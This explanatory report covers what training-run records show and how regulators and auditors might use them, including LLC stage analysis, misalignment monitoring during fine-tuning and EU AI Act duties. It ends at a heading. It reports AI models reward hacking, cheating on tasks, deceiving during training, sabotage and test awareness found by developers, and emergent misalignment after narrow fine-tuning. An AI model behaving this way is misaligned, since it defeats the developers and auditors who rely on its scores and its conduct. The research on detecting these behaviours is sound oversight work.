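# Reporting training-run dynamics to AI regulators and third-party auditors

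## What does a training run record, and who sees it?

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run is the whole process of adjusting those weights on data, from their starting values to their final ones. For a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, a run uses thousands of processors for weeks or months. Throughout the run, software logs information such as how well the model predicts its data, how large each adjustment is, and which machines have failed. "Training-run dynamics" refers to what these records show about how the model changed during training.

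The developer is the company or institute that trains the model, and it holds most of the records. A regulator is a public body with legal powers over developers, such as the European Commission's AI Office. A third-party auditor is an organisation independent of the developer that examines its models, records or practices. Regulators and auditors judge a model mainly by testing it after training. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe two weaknesses of this approach: a developer can tune a model to pass the tests, and nobody can check billions of weights for a hidden flaw the way a programmer reads through code. Training records provide further evidence about the model.

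### Training steps, loss and checkpoints

Training advances in steps. At each step the computers take a batch of text from the training data, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The loss is a single number for how poor those predictions were:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens in the batch. *Reversible Foundations*, an account of training a 120-billion-parameter model, gives a loss of about 2.40 at the end of pretraining (*Reversible Foundations* (2026) uses the same next-token loss), which means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 9 per cent on a geometric average. 

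The computers then calculate the gradient, which measures for each weight how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed. An algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradient to update each weight, moving it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A setting called the learning rate controls how far the weights move.

Marin, an open project that trains language models in public, illustrates the scale of a training run. Its final 32-billion-parameter model took 192,000 steps and about 6.4 trillion tokens. Most batches held 8,192 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 34 million tokens.

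The loss curve, the most familiar picture of a run, plots the loss against steps or tokens. Developers often smooth it before publishing it. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) shows an unsmoothed curve covering 17 trillion tokens and marks where the developer increased the batch size and where it changed the data mixture. Readers need those marks because new data can move the curve without any change in the model's quality.

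Most optimizers also store information from earlier training steps, called the optimizer state. The widely used Adam, for example, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Without the optimizer state, a restarted run would not continue on the same path. For that reason, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) carried it over by hand when they moved a run to more machines, as they describe in *Apertus 1.5*, the report on the latest models of a Swiss public project.

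A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in the run. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, so at two bytes each its weights take up about 810 GB. Resuming training also requires the optimizer state, which would add 3.24 TB if it holds two four-byte averages per parameter. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports measurements for Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. Each save wrote about 20 GB from each of 60 machines, or 1.2 TB in all. That is roughly twelve bytes per parameter, as expected for four-byte weights plus two four-byte averages.

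Developers save checkpoints often because machines fail. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its 405-billion-parameter model, about one every three hours. The Solar Open team saved roughly every two and a quarter hours during pretraining. Errors can also corrupt the checkpoints themselves, as happened at step 3,009 of the 120-billion-parameter run, and the developers had to continue from step 2,909.

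### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training turns the result into something people can use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order for the Allen Institute for AI's open models: training on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and an update to the model makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model can sometimes get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

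Pretraining and RL leave different records. A developer can fix the pretraining data in advance and store it once. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) explains that RL works online, so several copies of the model have to run and be scored while training continues. The run therefore produces much of the data, and a full record has to include the model's answers and their scores. The curve to watch is usually the average reward, but a rise doesn't necessarily mean the model has improved, because reward hacking also raises it.

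A released model's training history also includes repeated and abandoned runs. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days of pretraining and nine days of post-training on up to 1,024 processors, and the team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. Xu and colleagues discarded their first attempt at the opening stage for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model and started again.

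### Four kinds of record

Training telemetry is the data that software routinely logs during a run, such as loss, gradient size, learning rate and hardware use. On the Solar Open cluster, Lablup counted 751 metrics, sampled every 30 seconds, which filled about 126 GB in 55 days. Nearly all of that concerned machines and networks. The curves that describe the model itself take far less space. A hundred numbers at each of Marin's 192,000 steps would fit in about 150 MB.

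Companies other than the developer often hold telemetry too. Five companies shared the monitoring system for Solar Open, including the cloud operator, the chip maker and the storage supplier. Many teams also send their training curves to an outside logging service, and those copies can be lost. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), the last part of one loss curve is a line fitted through surviving points, because the logging service no longer returned the run and the detailed local file was missing.

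Structural measurements are statistics computed from a model's weights, gradients or internal activity that describe how the model is organised rather than how well it performs. One example is the local learning coefficient, a measure of the model's effective complexity. The result may be as small as one number per checkpoint, but computing it requires the checkpoint itself, so an outsider who wants to recompute it needs access to the weights. Ordinary training software does not log these measurements, so they exist only if somebody has chosen to compute them.

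The training transcript is by far the largest record. It contains the data, code, settings and checkpoints in enough detail for someone else to check how the model was made. The processed text for the first Apertus models took up about 63 TB, according to Coles and colleagues. Storage on the Solar Open cluster grew by about 510 TB in 55 days, mostly from checkpoints. Aguirre and Millet set a demanding standard, under which the transcript includes the code, procedure, data and resulting weights for every adjustment to the model.

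Even the developer may not have a complete record of a training run. The discarded Apertus 1.5 run trained without its high-quality English web text, mathematics and code. The files were spread across personal directories and not listed in one place, so the launch scripts found only part of the corpus and gave no warning. Records that survive can answer questions that training curves leave open. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model once scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team traced the result to a stored copy of the training data that contained the test questions in a different format.

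The compute total is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer works out this single figure from the size of the model and its data, or from hours of hardware use, which a cloud provider also knows. Developers rarely disclose it in full. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the pretraining documentation of 41 openly downloadable models or groups of models, and only two met their criterion for reporting the compute used in final training. For some of the others, the developers gave processor-hours or a budget without saying how they had arrived at the figure or which stages it covered.

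### What open projects have published

A few projects release nearly everything. Ettinger and colleagues published the checkpoints, datasets, code and training logs for every stage of Olmo 3. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first Apertus models, links to a public log of the main pretraining runs and plots loss and gradient size for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. That release and its 2026 successor both include intermediate checkpoints, and the report on the later models gives a frank account of what went wrong in training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major stage, including RL.

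Marin goes further in one respect by publishing while the run is still going. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that Marin's system logs settings, code versions, datasets, metrics and output files. Together, these records come close to a training transcript.

Some records of a training run can be public while others stay private. The public can download the training recipes, test results and training curves for 48 of the models in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), but not the weights, because only 16 other models were cleared for release. Outsiders who wanted to take structural measurements of the 48 would have to train them again.

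Islam and Zaman scored models on 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure. Models with open code and data met 16 on average, and models with only open weights met five. Part of that gap comes from the method, which used access to code and data both to sort the models and to score them. Their comparison of successive releases is more informative. Disclosure fell in 11 of 24 cases and rose in six. The fully open models are smaller and weaker than the frontier models that concern regulators most.

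### What developers of closed models publish

Developers of closed frontier models release neither weights nor training logs. Their main public document is the system card, which accompanies a new model and describes its capabilities and testing. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists investigations of reward hacking, sabotage and awareness of being tested (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI attributes the better behaviour of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to changes ranging from what was in the pretraining data to how answers were graded in RL. The company's evidence comes from tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card also has a section on how these tests relate to training.

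Some cards describe behaviour during training. Reading notes on the card for Claude Opus 4.5, at dave-engineer.pages.dev (2025), mention several pages on the most worrying case of deception that Anthropic observed while training the model. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a comparison of the model's internals before and after post-training, in which cheating on tasks increased more than any other kind of misbehaviour. Of these examples, this comparison is the closest to a report on training dynamics, but it covers only two points in time and doesn't show what happened between them.

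Closed developers sometimes disclose events in a run as well. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI held back some large RL runs until it had stricter safety requirements for their training environments, and restarted one on 28 August. Closed developers have published less about their training data. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no training data summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI in the form that European law prescribes. It gave top marks to the summary for Apertus.

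### Reporting, verifying and interpreting

The final loss of a training run is a fact, but reporting it still takes some care. The headline loss of the 120-billion-parameter model belongs to one named checkpoint. The loss at that step was 1.790, and the average over the last hundred steps was 1.780. The developers chose to report an average of this kind rather than the run's lowest value, which would have made the model look better.

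To verify the fact, someone else has to establish that it is true of the run that produced this model. Publication alone is not enough. Pythia, a family of models that researchers use to study training, comes with 154 public checkpoints for each size, and *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that one of them, at step 116,000 of the 1-billion-parameter model, is wrong. A checker also can't rely on training the model again and comparing the results, because the same code and data can yield different weights, as Aguirre and Millet point out. Checking therefore requires other methods, such as fixing records in advance with cryptographic fingerprints and repeating selected parts of the run.

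Experts who see the same accurate loss curve can disagree about what it implies about the model. Marin posted the loss curve of its 32-billion-parameter run, which had sharp spikes. According to Marin's public log, some observers told the team that the run was doomed, and others said it was probably fine. At first the loss recovered quickly after each spike, but at about step 80,000 the spikes became unmanageable and the team had to change the model's architecture. Much later, the training loss jumped to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text did not change. The team suspected its method of shuffling the data, and the jump did not recur with a better shuffle.

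The Apertus 1.5 curves could mislead in the other direction. In the first stage, the model learned text, images and sound together, and the combined loss stayed steady while the loss on text alone slowly rose. The combined loss then dropped at the start of the second stage, but only because the developers had stopped counting images and sound. In the discarded run, the text loss eventually recovered but the test scores did not. A regulator who received only the combined curve, even if it was fully verified, would have missed the model's decline on text and might have mistaken the later drop in loss for progress.

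A loss curve is easier to judge against a prediction made before the run. Before launching a 129-billion-parameter run in 2026, Marin publicly predicted a final loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*), and the actual final loss was lower. Outsiders could compare the result with a forecast that the developer could not adjust afterwards, although a loss close to the forecast is still little evidence of how the model will behave.

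## What can structural measurements taken during training tell an outsider?

A loss curve doesn't show how a model makes its predictions. Two models can reach the same loss even though one has memorised much of its training data and the other has learned a general rule that needs far less of its capacity. Structural measurements are meant to detect such differences. Researchers have used one of them, the local learning coefficient (LLC), to divide training runs into stages. These stages are useful to a regulator or auditor only if the boundaries between them correspond to changes in the model that matter outside the laboratory.

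### What the LLC measures

The loss can be pictured as a landscape over every possible setting of the weights, with low ground wherever the model predicts well. Around a trained model's position, a small move raises the loss at once in some directions but has little or no effect in others. Mathematicians call such a surface degenerate. The LLC measures how degenerate the surface is around one checkpoint. A low value means that the weights can change in many ways without harming the predictions, so the model is in effect using fewer weights.

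The idea comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different weights can produce the same behaviour. Take all the weight settings near a checkpoint whose loss is at most a small margin δ above the checkpoint's own, and call their volume V(δ). As δ shrinks, the volume shrinks approximately as

V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. The full formula also has a logarithmic factor.

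Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, give examples with three weights. If the loss rises with the square of each weight, each contributes ½ and the LLC is 3/2. If one weight has no effect on the loss, the LLC falls to 1. Dividing δ by 100 divides the volume by 1,000 in the first case and by 100 in the second. A weight whose effect rises with the fourth power contributes only ¼, so a surface with one squared term and two fourth-power terms also has an LLC of 1. Quite different surfaces can therefore have the same LLC. Multiplying the squared terms by positive constants changes how steep the valley is but not the LLC.

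### Estimating it from a checkpoint

Nobody can calculate that volume directly for a large neural network. Hoogland and colleagues used an estimator that Edmund Lau and others had introduced, which samples weights near the checkpoint and compares their loss with the checkpoint's:

λ̂(w\*) = nβ × [average of ℓ(w) − ℓ(w\*)]

Here λ̂ is the estimated LLC, w\* are the checkpoint's weights, w are weights sampled near them, and ℓ is the loss averaged over n examples. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the sampling favours weights with low loss. Because n and β appear only as a product, nβ acts as an effective amount of data. Hoogland and colleagues set it to m/ln m, where m is the number of examples in each sampling batch. With their batches of 100, nβ is about 21.7. If the sampled weights had an average loss 0.5 above the checkpoint's, the estimate would be about 11. On a more degenerate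 surface, the sampler finds other low-loss weights more easily, so the gap is smaller and the estimate is lower.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles a short, noisy training run that cannot go far from where it started. It begins at the checkpoint and repeats this update:

new w = w − (ε/2) · [nβ · gradient of the loss + γ(w − w\*)] + random noise

The gradient on one batch moves the weights towards lower loss. The second term pulls them back towards the checkpoint with a strength set by γ, and noise with variance ε shifts them randomly so that the updates sample different weights near the checkpoint. A sequence of updates is called a chain. The user averages the loss along each chain and then across several chains that start from the same checkpoint.

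The user has to choose ε, β, γ, the batch size, the data, the number and length of the chains, and whether to discard the early steps. For their main language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint. For a second model, they ran ten chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000. If ε is too small, the estimate does not settle before the chain ends. If the gradient term is too large, the estimate can diverge, and if γ is too small, the chain can escape to a better solution. Settings that work at the end of training can fail near the beginning, so the team tested them at several checkpoints. Someone repeating the work would need exact values. Hoogland and colleagues report their settings carefully, but they still give two values of γ for the main language model, 100 in the text and 200 in the table of settings.

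The theory also defines the LLC only at a local minimum, a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, and a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. The estimates were nonetheless stable throughout training when the pull back to the checkpoint was strong enough. Hoogland and colleagues describe the reason as an open problem.

### The stages in two small transformers

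Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC in two transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a public collection of text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from worked examples in its input.

Their reason for expecting stages came from Bayesian statistics, which describes how belief should shift between possible weights as data accumulates. In singular learning theory, the data favours the region of weights with the lowest value of approximately

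n · loss + λ · log n

With little data, the Bayesian posterior can favor a simple region with a low λ despite its higher loss. As n grows, the loss term grows faster than the logarithmic term, and at some point the posterior shifts to a more accurate and more complex region. Ordinary training is not Bayesian updating, so the team treated this as an analogy and tested whether it was useful.

To draw the boundaries between stages, the researchers estimated the LLC at saved checkpoints, fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. They placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, meaning that its slope was zero or at a local low close to zero. They then looked for changes in the model that matched each stage. Several of these changes involved attention heads, the components that let a transformer draw on earlier tokens. An induction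 head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again.

| Model | Stage | Training steps | Matching changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions come close to bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another |
| | LM2 | 900–6,500 | The model starts to use token positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
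| | LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | First-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token; the LLC falls |
| | LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form in the second layer; the model makes better use of earlier text |
| | LM5 | After 17,000 | None found |
| Regression model | LR1 | 0–1,000 | The model learns the best prediction that ignores the worked examples |
| | LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | The model learns to use the examples |
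| | LR3 and LR4 | 40,000–126,000 and 126,000–320,000 | Performance on unusually large inputs gets worse; many normalisation weights go to zero; the LLC falls |
| | LR5 | After 320,000 | None found |

None of the language model's stage boundaries stood out in its loss curve. In the regression model, the first two boundaries stood out, but those between LR3 and LR4 and between LR4 and LR5 did not. The later regression stages are the most interesting for an outsider, because the model kept improving on typical inputs while becoming less reliable on unusual ones. Someone reading the loss curve would have seen only the improvement. The falling LLC showed that something else was changing, but the team had to test the model on unusual inputs to find out what.

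The boundaries were fairly repeatable across five runs with different random starting weights and data order. The first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared every time, though the last language stage split into further parts in three of the five language runs. The team also tried curvature measures on the regression model, but these missed three of its four boundaries.

The match between stages and changes is weaker evidence than the boundaries. The researchers drew the boundaries first and then looked for measures that changed around the same time, and a long enough search would probably find such a measure for most stages. They call their results preliminary and have not shown that a change in degeneracy causes the change in behaviour.

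An experiment does support one of the matched changes. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had earlier studied 34 transformers and found that every model with more than one layer went through an abrupt change after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that the benefit models drew from earlier text rose during this change from less than 0.15 nats, a unit of loss, to about 0.4. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes how Olsson's team then changed the architecture so that induction could happen within a single layer. One-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models went through the change earlier. The result is good evidence that forming the circuit produces the ability, but it doesn't depend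 on the LLC.

### The scale reached since 2024

Later work has estimated the LLC for larger models and for individual parts of a model. George Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated it for each attention head in a two-layer transformer and found that heads with the same function had similar LLC curves over training. Barez and colleagues note that the method takes a lot of computation and that researchers have demonstrated it only on toy models.

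The largest model with published LLC estimates across its checkpoints appears to be the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, one of a family of research models with public checkpoints. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compared the LLC with how far each model could be compressed before its loss rose by a set amount. One method was quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Models with higher LLCs were generally harder to compress, and for quantization the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

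Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so compression is useful as a second measure of complexity. Its agreement with the LLC estimates suggests that they pick up something real at billions of parameters. The result does not extend the stage findings to that size, because Urdshals and colleagues set out to test the estimates, not to match stage boundaries with abilities. Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet worked on both papers, so a replication by an unconnected team would add a good deal. Researchers can test the sampling itself more strictly on artificial cases. *From Global to Local*, a 2025 benchmark, provides network weights whose exact LLC follows from a formula. For one type of test case, though, it identifies a step in the exact calculation as the main obstacle to using larger networks.

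Other structural measurements have been made on models of similar size. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks the weights that turn a model's internal state into token predictions, using 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) measures how compactly a model represents its input. It reports that Pythia-6.9B was still expanding its representations late in pretraining, which it interprets as a sign of too little training. An outsider could use that conclusion, but it concerns the length of the run and has no direct bearing on safety.

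All of these models are small by current standards. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has almost 60 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model with LLC estimates. No developer of a closed frontier model appears to have published an LLC curve.

### Monitoring for misalignment during fine-tuning

The best evidence that an internal measurement can mark the start of unwanted behaviour comes from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make a model give dangerous answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

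Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, looked for an early sign of emergent misalignment in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Before fine-tuning, they found seven directions in each model's internal activity, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find the harmlessness direction, for example, they gave the model five instructions to be safe and five to ignore safety, combined each with 30 questions, and took the difference between the average activity under the two sets of instructions. Every ten steps during fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and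 measured how far its average activity had moved along the seven directions.

For each model, the team fitted a statistical predictor that estimated the rate of misaligned answers from these seven movements. They fitted it on 48 fine-tuning runs over four datasets and tested it on 36 runs over three others. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the actual answers, and a checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its scored answers were misaligned. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The predictor missed about four of these (1.8 per cent) and wrongly flagged about five of the rest (2.0 per cent). In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged the danger at or before the checkpoint where the misaligned share passed 6 per cent.

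These results are strong for a test that needs few resources, but the conditions were favourable. The team fitted the predictor to examples of the failure it was meant to detect, and the dangerous test data was risky financial and professional advice, which resembles the medical advice used for fitting. Checkpoints within a run are also alike, so 468 of them provide less evidence than 468 separate models would. Harmless fine-tuning moved the models too. Two runs of the same Llama model moved equally far along the main direction of change, yet 4 per cent of one run's answers were misaligned and 29 per cent of the other's. Only the full set of seven measurements distinguished the two runs. When the team trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the size of the movement reached its limit within ten steps and no longer showed how far the model had gone. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that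 a new architecture, training method or starting point may require a new calibration.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from simpler statistics. Edward Turner and others had linked the start of emergent misalignment to a spike in gradient size and a sudden turn in the direction of the LoRA weights. Rao's team fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also tried the reverse order. They measured the turn by comparing the weights at each step with those five steps earlier and five steps later.

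The model did become misaligned, but neither statistic reliably showed when. The clearest gradient spikes came when the team switched datasets. Another spike and a sharp turn appeared at about step 200 of the first phase, with no matching rise in misaligned answers, and the turn did not recur in later phases. The weights kept changing direction whether the model was getting better or worse. This evidence is limited because it comes from one model and mainly one dataset, and because the team compared the turn in a run with a minimal adapter to misalignment scores from a run with a larger one. The team also found that its safe answers were longer than the risky ones, which made the model's recovery look faster and more lasting than it was. An accidental feature of the data can therefore mislead people who monitor the model's behaviour as well as those who monitor its internals.

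The two studies probably differ because the teams measured different things. Rao and colleagues looked for a general sign of sudden change, as in the LLC method. Nghiem and colleagues measured movement along directions chosen for their connection to safety, and calibrated these measurements against actual misbehaviour. For now, the calibrated approach is more promising, though it can be relied on only for failures similar to those in its calibration data.

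### Could monitoring move safety work into training?

Kendiukhov argues that studying how models develop could shift safety work "from post-training auditing to during-training governance". He compares analysing a finished model to an autopsy, which explains a death but comes too late to prevent it. If developers could recognise the early signs of a dangerous ability, they could intervene before the model acquired it.

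In the process Barez and colleagues describe, a developer would first decide what range of some quantity was acceptable and how to respond to a breach. It would then monitor that quantity at each checkpoint and respond to any breach as planned, for example by changing the data or returning to an earlier checkpoint. Afterwards, it would test whether the problem had gone away and stayed away. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this process. Nghiem and colleagues monitored against a fixed threshold. Runjin Chen and others have steered a model's internal activity during fine-tuning to limit how far it acquires an unwanted trait. In reinforcement learning, a predictor forecast reward hacking with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It used measures such as how far the model had drifted and how varied its outputs were. According to Barez and colleagues, no published system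 carries out the whole process at scale.

The LLC is further from this kind of use. Barez and colleagues describe its evidence as largely retrospective, because researchers have matched changes in the curve to known events after training ended. Nobody has yet used it to predict a transition. Hoogland and colleagues' method of drawing boundaries makes prediction harder, because it identifies a levelling-off partly from later checkpoints. In a live run, the developer would have to train for some time past a boundary before it could be confident the boundary was there.

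Final testing would still be necessary with monitoring. If an ability can appear within a short stretch of training, a clean result at one checkpoint offers limited assurance about the next. On present evidence, Kendiukhov's claim is plausible for fine-tuning runs in which the developer already knows what failure to look for, and even there the measurement serves to trigger behavioural tests. Monitoring remains a research aim for pretraining and for dangers that nobody has described in advance.

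### The dispute over what a boundary means

The only full match between LLC stages and behaviour comes from models with at most 3 million parameters, so some critics would first question whether it extends to larger models. The best reply is behavioural evidence from Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025). In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, they examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. In every model, predictions followed the frequencies of single words and then of progressively longer sequences. This order resembles the first two stages of Hoogland's language model, so early development at least seems to follow a common path. It's less clear what this implies for abilities such as planning a cyberattack, which would appear much later in training and only in far more capable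 models.

A second dispute concerns the choices involved in drawing the boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues list four that affect the result: the interval between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of ordinary or logarithmic time, and how close to zero the slope has to be. They point out that once these are fixed, software can draw the boundaries without further human judgement. This makes the result reproducible, but a developer can still try several settings and pick the version it prefers. Fixing the settings before the run would deal with this, but it would not reduce the noise late in training, which was high enough that the team drew no conclusions from the apparent subdivisions of the last language stage.

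Researchers also disagree about whether abrupt transitions are real. Rylan Schaeffer and others have argued that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because of all-or-nothing scoring. A model's chance of solving a problem may rise smoothly while its count of fully correct answers jumps. Barez and colleagues accept this for some cases but cite studies that also found sharp changes in continuous measures and in internal activity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, proposes using the term "phase transition" only when a separate statistic distinguishes the two regimes, is connected to the mechanism behind the change, and shifts more sharply as the model, data or compute grows. The LLC is separate from the test scores it is meant to explain, but no one has shown that its boundaries become sharper with scale, and Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger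 models to be more gradual.

Gradual change is a serious problem for anyone relying on boundaries as a warning. In one controlled experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, many attention heads slowly developed induction-like behaviour, and the abrupt improvement came only from their combined effect. An ability can also grow steadily without ever producing a plateau in the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to appear in the curve. Measurements of individual components or of particular kinds of data might detect smaller changes, but someone would first have to decide which components and data to examine.

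The most important objection for regulators is that no published work links an LLC boundary to a dangerous capability. Defenders can cite induction heads as proof that internal changes sometimes produce a new ability, and Nghiem's results as proof that an internal signal can track harmful behaviour. But in neither case did a boundary in an LLC curve mark the emergence of a dangerous capability. Finding such a case would require testing for the dangerous capability at each of a series of checkpoints from a capable model.

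### Reading a reported boundary

Suppose a developer tells an auditor that the LLC curve levelled off two-thirds of the way through pretraining. If the developer also shares the settings used for the estimate, and the auditor can confirm the estimate from the checkpoints, the auditor can conclude that the relationship between the weights and the loss began to change differently at about that point. If repeated runs showed similar boundaries, the result would be less likely to be an accident of sampling, but developers would rarely have repeated runs at frontier scale.

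The auditor would then have a reason to test and compare the checkpoints on either side of the boundary. That is probably the best use of the measurement today, because testing every checkpoint thoroughly would cost too much. If a boundary has no obvious cause, the auditor could also ask the developer what it changed in the data or training settings at that time, since changing the dataset was enough to produce gradient spikes in Rao's experiment.

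The auditor could not tell from the boundary what the model had learned, or whether the change was harmful, harmless or beneficial. A fall in the LLC would not resolve this, because the LLC fell both during the early formation of a useful circuit in Hoogland's language model and as the regression model became less reliable. A higher LLC would not show that one company's model was more dangerous than another's, since the value depends on the architecture, the data and the sampling settings. Even if a developer reported no boundaries, the auditor would still need to run the usual tests for dangerous capabilities.

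## What do frontier-model laws require developers to disclose about training?

An auditor can test the checkpoints on either side of a stage boundary only if the developer has kept them and will share them. No frontier-model law yet requires developers to do either routinely. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, because it requires developers to document how they trained a model and allows the regulator to ask for more. American laws mostly cover how a company manages severe risks and what it must report after something goes wrong.

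### Technical documentation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, and calls their developers "providers". Their duties began on 2 August 2025, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The most important duty for training records is in Article 53. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires each provider to write technical documentation of its model, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", and keep it up to date. The provider hands over this documentation only when the AI Office or a national authority asks for it.

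The minimum contents set by Annex XI of the Act include the training process, the design choices, the training time and "other relevant details". A developer could plausibly meet these requirements with a few pages describing the order of the training stages, the methods, the reasons for the main choices and the number of days training took. Loss curves and saved checkpoints would be optional. Because "other relevant details" is vague, an official might argue that it covers a long series of loss spikes, while the developer might reply that the final training time is enough.

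Article 53 does not clearly cover abandoned work, such as the discarded Apertus 1.5 run. It concerns the documentation "of the model", which a provider could reasonably take to mean the run that produced the released weights. The discarded run may nonetheless be the more informative record for someone studying how training goes wrong.

Article 53 also lets the Commission prescribe how providers measure and calculate two of the documentation items in Annex XI, so that the results are "comparable and verifiable". The Commission can also amend the annex "in light of evolving technological developments". This second power matters more for structural measurements, because the Commission could add a new heading without reopening the whole Act. It would do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

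Providers must also write two documents that don't cover training dynamics. One explains a model's capabilities and limitations to companies that want to build products on it. The other is a public summary of the content used for training, and Blankvoort and colleagues could not find this summary for three large developers. Developers of openly licensed models don't have to write the technical documentation or the explanation for other companies, unless the model is in the Act's highest risk class. Regulators lose little information by exempting projects such as Olmo and Marin, which already publish far more than Article 53 requires.

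### Models with systemic risk and the Code of Practice

That highest class is general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable models, identified largely by their training compute. According to European Commission guidance, their providers must also notify the Commission, evaluate the models, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Article 55, which contains most of these duties, covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its large pretraining run. A provider therefore cannot easily argue that the law covers nothing before release.

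The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025 (European Commission, 2025). Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign at the time. Providers that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to convince the Commission that they comply by another adequate means. In the transparency chapter, signatories commit to drawing up the documentation required by Article 53 and keeping it current.

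The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it is the only instrument here under which developers give a regulator an account of training without being asked. Around the time of release, signatories give the AI Office a model report that covers how they developed the model, including the training method and data, the results of their evaluations, and the measures they took against the risks they found. The description of development is general, so a developer could write it without mentioning how the loss or any other quantity changed during the run.

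Under the same chapter, signatories agree to repeat lighter evaluations at trigger points over a model's life. Each developer chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in its safety framework. The code's examples include a period of time, an amount of training compute and a stage of development.

A stage boundary could serve as such a trigger point. A developer might commit to running dangerous-capability tests whenever the LLC curve levelled off, which is close to the use that seemed most promising in the research on small models. Nothing in the code prevents this, and the law would not need amending. However, a developer can confirm a boundary only in hindsight, whereas it knows exactly when it has used another 10 per cent of its compute. A cautious developer would therefore use structural triggers in addition to the fixed schedule. The code also lets each company choose its own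 trigger points, so an AI Office official might find nothing to compare between two model reports.

The Act sets a separate threshold for reporting incidents. It defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A worrying measurement during training is therefore not a serious incident by itself.

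### The first binding requests for information

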